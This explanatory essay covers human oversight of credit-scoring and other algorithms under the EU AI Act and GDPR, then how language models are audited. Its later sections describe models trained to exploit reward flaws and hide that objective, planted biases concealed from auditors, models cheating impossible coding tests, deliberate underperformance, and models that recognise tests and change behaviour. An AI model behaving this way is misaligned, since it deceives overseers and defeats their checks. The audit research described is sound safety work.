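Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A points table for credit would help with some of them:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | How a points table would help |
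|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | It shows which facts the score ignores, but not how often the score is wrong |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | It doesn't |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | It shows how many points each fact contributed |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | It may suggest a reason to override, but gives nobody the authority to do so |
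| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar | It doesn't |

Clause (b) requires only awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that, by focusing on providers, the Act neglects how design and context cause the bias. A loan officer who has two minutes for each application may know about automation bias but have no time to resist it.

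Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on a street camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration and border control.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires enough transparency for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must include information on the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The Article does not require that a person be able to follow the model's calculation, so a black-box model can comply if it comes with adequate information.

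Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Banks can satisfy the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, include credit scoring and recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later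 changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that introduces a points table now and makes no significant changes to its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement for competent overseers remains.

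### Three readings of the duty

The Act's wording supports at least three accounts of what providers and deployers owe, and the user studies bear differently on each.

| Reading | Support in the text | What would satisfy it | What the user studies imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to provide information | Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain | Complete and clear documents | Very little |
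| A duty to make the overseer capable | Article 14(4) requires that overseers "are enabled" to understand, interpret and override | Overseers who can do these things when asked | Transparency helps with interpretation if the model is very short, but may not help people spot errors |
| A duty to achieve effective correction | Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" | Overseers who catch enough of the system's errors in practice | Transparency does not establish this, and sometimes made correction worse |

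Under the first reading, a provider that supplies the points table and good instructions has probably done enough. A null result about users' decisions would be irrelevant because the provider never promised better decisions.

The second reading fits Article 14(4) best, since a person can be able to do something without doing it every time. The two-input formula helped participants predict the model's output, which gives transparency some support here because predicting an output is close to interpreting it correctly. But the improvement did not extend to the eight-input formula or to correcting errors. The participants also had none of the training that Article 26 requires. A provider could reasonably cite a short formula as helping to meet clause (c), but would need other evidence for clause (a).

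On the third reading, the burden of proof changes what a null result implies. A scientist can leave the question open after a null result from a small study, but a provider must undergo a conformity assessment, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether a system meets its requirements. If effective correction is required, a provider with only an inconclusive study has not demonstrated it, even if the oversight works. However, Article 14(2) requires only that oversight "shall aim to" reduce risks, which suggests that legislators did not mean to guarantee a result. The courts have not settled this because the duties do not yet apply.

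### Green's argument that oversight rules legitimise bad systems

A law that requires only information or capability could make matters worse if people assume it ensures that errors are corrected. This is Ben Green's central worry in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that a person has discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

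Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They often reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice, and automation bias persists even after training and instructions to check the system. Requiring oversight nonetheless reassures legislators and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

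Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores when sentencing as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, it raises all the concerns about errors and fair procedure that had troubled the court.

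An example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the investigators had not chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green is less careful about transparency, citing Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues for the claim that it reduces people's ability to detect and correct errors. Their apartment experiments found this only under some conditions, and not when the screen carried a warning. Transparency can therefore hinder oversight, but simply adding a warning may remove the problem.

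Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. If the evidence were insufficient, the agency could not use the algorithm to inform people's decisions. Otherwise, it would publish the justification and wait for the public to review and approve it before using the algorithm. Transparent models might be more useful under this scheme than under the laws Green criticises, because reviewers could read the model before anyone relied on it. This advantage would depend on the auditing benefit, which nobody has yet measured.

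One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes other than catching errors. *Better together* connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. Someone who listens to an applicant may be worth employing even if the error rate stays the same. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but not to rely on them to catch a faulty model.

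Green's standard of evidence may also be too strict. If a form of oversight helps but an agency tests it in a study with 20% power, the study has an 80% chance of a null result, which would force the agency to give up the algorithm. The agency would go back to decisions by unaided people, whose mistakes nobody has to justify in the same way. A workable rule would have to specify how large a benefit the study must be able to detect.

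Green accepts that better procedures may improve oversight, such as having people decide before they see the algorithm's advice and making them explain each override in writing. People in the third apartment experiment decided first, which may be why seeing the formula did not make it harder for them to correct the model's mistakes.

### Evidence from professional overseers

Much of the evidence against oversight comes from studies of laypeople, but some professionals have done badly too. According to Green, judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants despite a risk assessment's recommendation to release them, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. London police officers judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. But Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare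 staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment to test whether human resources and banking staff, the people the AI Act would make overseers, would prevent an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

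The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each person added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens that grew to 300, and chose how many to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained random forests to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which lowered the banking model's measured accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

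The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, and paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a LIME-generated grade for each characteristic. The researchers also told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

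The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they did not follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
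| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI, which favoured men and Germans | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

These professionals had a warning, a summary of what the AI favoured and a grade for every characteristic. That would satisfy much of a duty to provide information, but the generic AI still shifted their choices towards men. The AI was a black box with a post-hoc explanation, so the experiment did not test a transparent model. Everyone who saw the recommendations also saw the detailed grades, so the experiment cannot show whether the grades helped or hindered.

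EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim but are weaker evidence for the second, because the study compared people using an AI with people working alone, whereas an oversight law adds a person to a system that might otherwise decide by itself. The professionals followed the generic AI so loosely that they may well have discriminated less than the AI would have on its own.

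In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, they said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the score. Article 26 would give them training and authority, but authority is of limited use to an overseer who doesn't know what counts as a good reason to override the score.

### When human involvement is meaningful

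The GDPR already applies, and it treats human involvement differently from the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Organisations that rely on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

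A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidance, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) closed a related loophole. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients decided whether to lend.

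The Court of Justice held that the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also pointed out that, under SCHUFA's argument, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

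Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on how banks use a score. A score that lenders treated as one consideration among many might therefore fall outside Article 22, whether or not it is readable. In the apartment experiments, people followed a visible formula about as closely as a hidden one, so a lender should not expect a points table to make its staff rely less on the score.

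Britain has kept the test of meaningful human involvement but loosened the rules for decisions that lack it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old law generally prohibited significant decisions of this kind, with narrow exceptions, while the new one, in effect since 5 February 2026, is more permissive and relies on safeguards. A British lender whose staff merely approve the score therefore faces extra duties in most cases, while a European one may be breaking the law unless an exception applies.

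The meaning of "meaningful" is still unsettled. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines the term.

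Regulators may judge human involvement by how often people disagree with the system. Green reports that some official guidance already treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is in fact automated. This standard gives organisations a reason to override the system more often, even if doing so doesn't improve decisions.

### A lender's points score

Suppose a lender uses the invented points table, which accepts anyone with 50 points or more. An algorithm learned the points from past loans, and a loan officer reviews each result. If staff had written the table by hand, it might not count as AI, because the Act's definition covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

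To document its oversight, the lender could file the provider's instructions, figures on the score's accuracy and a list of relevant facts the score omits. It could add training records, the names of officers with authority to override the score, and a procedure for suspending it. It would also keep the system's logs for at least six months, as Article 26 requires. These records would probably satisfy a duty to provide information.

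The points table could also help an officer directly. The applicant who scored 45 lost 15 points for one late payment. If the file contains a letter from another bank admitting it recorded that late payment by mistake, the correct score is 60 and the officer should approve the loan. An officer with the table can see that the letter changes the outcome. The documents don't show whether a busy officer would notice this.

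The lender could find out by giving officers 40 test files in which the score is wrong eight times, each time with a clue like the letter. Here are invented results for two teams:

| | Score alone | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overridden | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Right scores overridden | 0 of 32 | 6 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 32 (80%) | 28 (70%) | 36 (90%) |

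Both teams overrode one score in five, so their logs would look equally meaningful to a regulator who counted overrides. But Team A made the decisions worse and Team B made them better. For yes-or-no decisions:

change in accuracy = share of scores overridden × (2q − 1)

Overrides improve accuracy only if the score was wrong in more than half of them. It was wrong in 25% of Team A's overrides and 75% of Team B's.

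The lender cannot get q from its ordinary records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It needs test files with known answers.

To learn whether the points table helps, the lender could show it to half the officers and give the others only the score. Suppose officers without the table correct 25% of the wrong scores, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. It would need about 152 wrong scores in each group if the results were independent. If each officer reviews eight wrong scores, and the correlation between one officer's results is 0.2, it would need about 46 officers per group. A small lender could not manage this, but a provider that sells the same score to many lenders could, and Article 14 already makes the provider responsible for identifying oversight measures.

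If the table made no difference, the lender could still keep it for bank examiners and refused applicants, but could not cite it as proof that its officers catch errors. The lender might do better to test a change in procedure, such as having officers write down a decision before they see the score.

Any such test will probably overstate how well the officers catch wrong scores, because one score in five is wrong in these files, there is always a visible clue, and people look harder when they know they are being tested. Mixing a few test files into the officers' normal work would give a more realistic result.

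## What follows for overseeing more capable AI systems

A lender can at least print its points table, but there is no equivalent for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized example, has about 70 billion weights and uses all of them to produce each word.

An additive model would not work either, because it would add up one effect per word and so give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Rudin's claim that transparent models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones was about tabular data. No transparent model writes text or code as well as a large neural network, so Rudin's rule, which applies only when a transparent model performs equally well, does not cover language models.

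Researchers have tried two substitutes: training language models whose parts are easier to read, and building tools for reading the internals of ordinary models.

### Language models with readable circuits

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained at OpenAI. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can trace.

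The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

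The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled a task's circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the model did much worse at the task.

Reading another circuit exposed a fault. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, so the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake when tested, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Finding the fault was much like an examiner spotting the swapped late-payments row, except that the researchers could also confirm it by testing.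 As in the pneumonia project, though, no second team looked for the same fault using queries alone.

With this method, understanding each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and the team had picked those circuits because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that training a leading model this way is infeasible. They hope instead to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. They also suggest training a sparse counterpart to an ordinary model for one narrow but important subject, such as deception.

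A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining many weights individually is not enough to follow the whole calculation. Even these models are therefore not transparent in the way a points table is.

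### Sparse autoencoders and their critics

As an ordinary language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. A common version is trained to minimise:

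loss = squared error in rebuilding the activations + λ × total size of the entries

A larger λ forces more entries to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry, called a feature, will stand for one concept. They usually have a language model label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

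This post-hoc explanation is disputed in the same way as transparent models. Its defenders expect it to help auditors, and its critics ask for results on real tasks.

In 2025, several teams looked for such results and mostly failed to find them. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful user requests, including some disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data. They compared sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

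Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result on a wider set of tasks. According to Peng and colleagues, the paper covered 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and classifiers built on features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. In another large evaluation, Wu and colleagues found that asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using features. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni's team recalls being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. The experiment with randomly highlighted hotel reviews is another reason to check promising results against a strong comparison.

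Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests used concepts chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder discards some of the information in the activations, so it is no surprise that a classifier trained on the full activations does at least as well. They argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for listing concepts that nobody had thought to look for, such as headline themes that predict how many people will engage with a headline. An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model needs help finding such concepts.

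Like the move from users to auditors, this reply draws a reasonable distinction and makes testable predictions, but the evidence so far is mixed. Smith and colleagues found features useful for discovering a flaw in their own data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But they think they could plausibly have found it without sparse autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on such problems with simpler methods. A discovery tool should also miss little, yet in an artificial test where the true features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

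It is also hard to know whether a label correctly describes a feature's role in the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good label predicts which texts will activate a feature, but does not show that the feature affects the model's output. It adds that automatic labelling can score well even on random structure. To show that a feature matters, researchers have to change it and observe how the model's output changes. Lee and colleagues report that such changes often affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. Deleting the asthma term from an additive model avoids these problems because the effect on every prediction is known in advance.

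Some researchers have accepted the critics' demand. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the DeepMind team has stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges its methods by their performance on measurable tasks connected to safety.

### Auditing games

An auditing game is a planted-fault test for language models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated it without knowing what was wrong:

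| Teams | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights, its training data and queries | All three found the objective |
| One | Queries alone | Did not find it |

This is weaker support for seeing inside a model than it looks, because the three successful teams also had the training data, so their success cannot be credited to the weights. Four teams is also a very small sample. If all four were equally able and exactly one was bound to fail, the team that could only query the model would have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed.

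Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor that can start afresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flattered its users, another quietly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit to it, which made 56 models.

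The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. With an ordinary chat window it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They made the audited model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the auditor chose, while a helper model supplied varied prompts. These tools need broader query access than a chat window gives, but they do not look inside the model or need its weights.

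Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average effect of the five internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Good examples only | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Good examples only | Almost none |
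| Documents describing the behaviour | Good and bad examples | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Good and bad examples | Down 3.8 points |

The averages hide some successes. In one set of models, the auditor with only a chat window noticed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed the bias in eight of 16, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask the right questions. This is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. But two of the prompt-only tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

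Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools wasted the auditor's time. One pushed the model's activations toward honesty, which made the model report faults it did not have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. The two-input formula similarly helped the people pricing apartments predict the model's output but not use the model.

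These results may not hold for faults that arise by themselves. The researchers planted each behaviour deliberately with a short burst of extra training, and a fault that arises by itself may be more spread out and harder to find by any method. The main results also come from only one base model. They contrast with the result of another game, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in which, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

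The way researchers plant a fault can affect an audit's result as much as the auditor's tools do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and gave an AI auditor 15 turns to find each one. The auditor could use two of those turns on a tool that read the model's internals. With queries alone, it succeeded more often when the model stated its bias more often (a correlation of 0.79), and the pattern was similar when it had the other tools. A high success rate may therefore show mainly that the model often stated its planted fault.

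These studies all used ordinary neural networks and tested whether extra tools for inspecting a model's internals worked better than extra ways of querying it. None compared a transparent model with a black box, so they are closer to the audits of clinical models than to the trial that could settle the argument about points tables.

### What a simulated judge did with the features

An auditor may fail because a tool reveals too little or because the auditor uses what it reveals poorly. Guo and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by applying their measures of an explanation's value to a small audit.

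They trained two language models on online comments, one on toxic comments and one on the rest. In each case, a judge saw the start of a comment and the text that one of the two models wrote next, and had to say which kind of model it was. The judge was not a person but Qwen3-14B, another language model, which answered with and without descriptions of the most important sparse autoencoder features. The gain is the change in the share of correct answers:

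| Features shown | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| 2 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |
| 4 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |
| 5 | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) |

Even five features improved the judge's accuracy by only four percentage points, but they contained far more information than the judge used. Guo and colleagues estimate that an ideal reasoner who saw only the top three could achieve about 96% of the improvement possible with all the information in the case. A fourth and fifth feature added almost nothing for that reasoner, although the real judge kept improving. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge needed help, such as training, to use the features.

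The null result with one or two features was mostly evidence about the judge, but if someone had measured only that gain, it would have looked like evidence that the features were uninformative. The instructions may have contributed to the result, because they told the judge to base its answer on the generated text first. The judge also had only two models to tell apart, one of which was trained only on toxic comments. Features that distinguish these two models might be much less useful to a real auditor, who does not know what the possible faults are.

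### When the auditor is an AI

Using an AI as the auditor makes it practical to run far more investigations than human experts could. *AuditBench* included 13 × 56 × 16 = 11,648 investigations, if every combination had its full 16 runs. An AI auditor can also repeat an audit after every update to a model, with no memory of what it found last time.

Repeating an audit helps most with faults that the auditor finds occasionally. If one run has a one-in-16 chance of noticing the bias against AI regulation, ten independent runs have about a 48% chance of noticing it at least once. Repetition does not help with a fault that the auditor never looks for. With only a chat window, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of its 64 runs on the four models that had it, but rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff.

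More runs also produce more guesses to check. Ten runs with ten guesses each produce 100 guesses. If each successful list contained exactly one correct guess, only about 6% of all guesses would be correct, even with the best tool. Some of the others may describe real quirks that the researchers did not plant, but someone has to check which ones do.

Like a loan officer, that person receives advice from an AI in case after case, and has to follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. The user studies were weak evidence about experts who examine a model themselves, but they are better evidence about people who review an AI auditor's reports, because these reviewers are again users of an AI's advice. A persuasive account of a model's internals might lead them to accept a false finding, just as one of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study accepted the spike at age 38.

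Findings about a model's behaviour can be easier to check than findings about its internals. If the auditor reports that a model praises Anthropic's staff and criticises everyone else, a person can send the same essay twice, once with a note saying that the writer works at Anthropic, and compare the replies. They don't need to understand the network or trust the auditor. If the auditor reports that feature 4,071 makes the model deceptive, a person can check this only by relying on the sparse autoencoder, the label that another AI wrote for the feature, and a way to change only that feature. An institution that uses AI auditors could reasonably require them to turn any finding about internals into a behaviour that a person can reproduce.

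It could also slip models with known faults into the auditor's workload and count how many of the faults the auditor finds. This measures the auditor directly, although a good score on planted faults does not guarantee a good score on natural ones.

The spread of AI auditors raises the question of who needs to be able to read a model. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent models for tabular data that were accurate and that a language model could simulate from a written description. One of the new models predicted almost as well as TabPFN, the foundation model for tables, by average rank. A language model could answer 71% of test questions about it, compared with 17% for TabPFN. Giving AI agents a collection of the new models improved the quality of their data analysis by between 8% and 73%, depending on the agent.

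Here, unlike in the apartment experiments, models that were easier to simulate were associated with better work. But another language model graded that work, and the task was to analyse data, not to find faults. Singh and colleagues also replaced the usual human participants with a language model, so their scores do not measure how well a person could follow the new models. If only an AI can read a model, a person who wants to check the AI's reading has to go back to testing behaviour.

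### Internals or behaviour

Overseers of language models also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, indicates that this reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight. People draw opposite conclusions from this trend.

Readable internals matter more as AI systems become more capable. Two models may give the same answers for different reasons, only one of which may hold up in a new situation, and nobody can test every possible input. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, also warns that leading models are increasingly able to recognise a test and change their behaviour during it, which a points table cannot do. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, looking at its internals may be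 the only way to find out before it goes into use.

The other conclusion is that overseers should put more weight on behavioural tests, because they can check the results and because these tests currently find more faults. AISI also lists interpretable internal representations among the properties of today's systems that may disappear as developers change how they build them, so the advantage of examining internals may not last.

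The evidence favours the second view as a guide to what auditors should rely on now. In *AuditBench*, an auditor with limited resources would have done best to put them into better prompts. But this does not show that testing behaviour is good enough. On the hardest models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from conversations and been trained to conceal it using both good and bad examples, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool of either kind raised the auditor's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over a chat window alone.

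The case for continuing to study model internals depends on what developers and auditors must give up to do it. If developers had to build only sparse models, they would lose most of what makes current systems useful, and no plausible gain in auditing has been shown to justify that. Tools that interpret an ordinary model don't reduce its abilities. They mainly require computing power, research time and the auditor's attention, so even a modest chance that they will expose a fault that testing misses could make them worth having. That chance has to be measured for each tool because, as the honesty tool shows, an auditor can do worse with a bad tool than with none.
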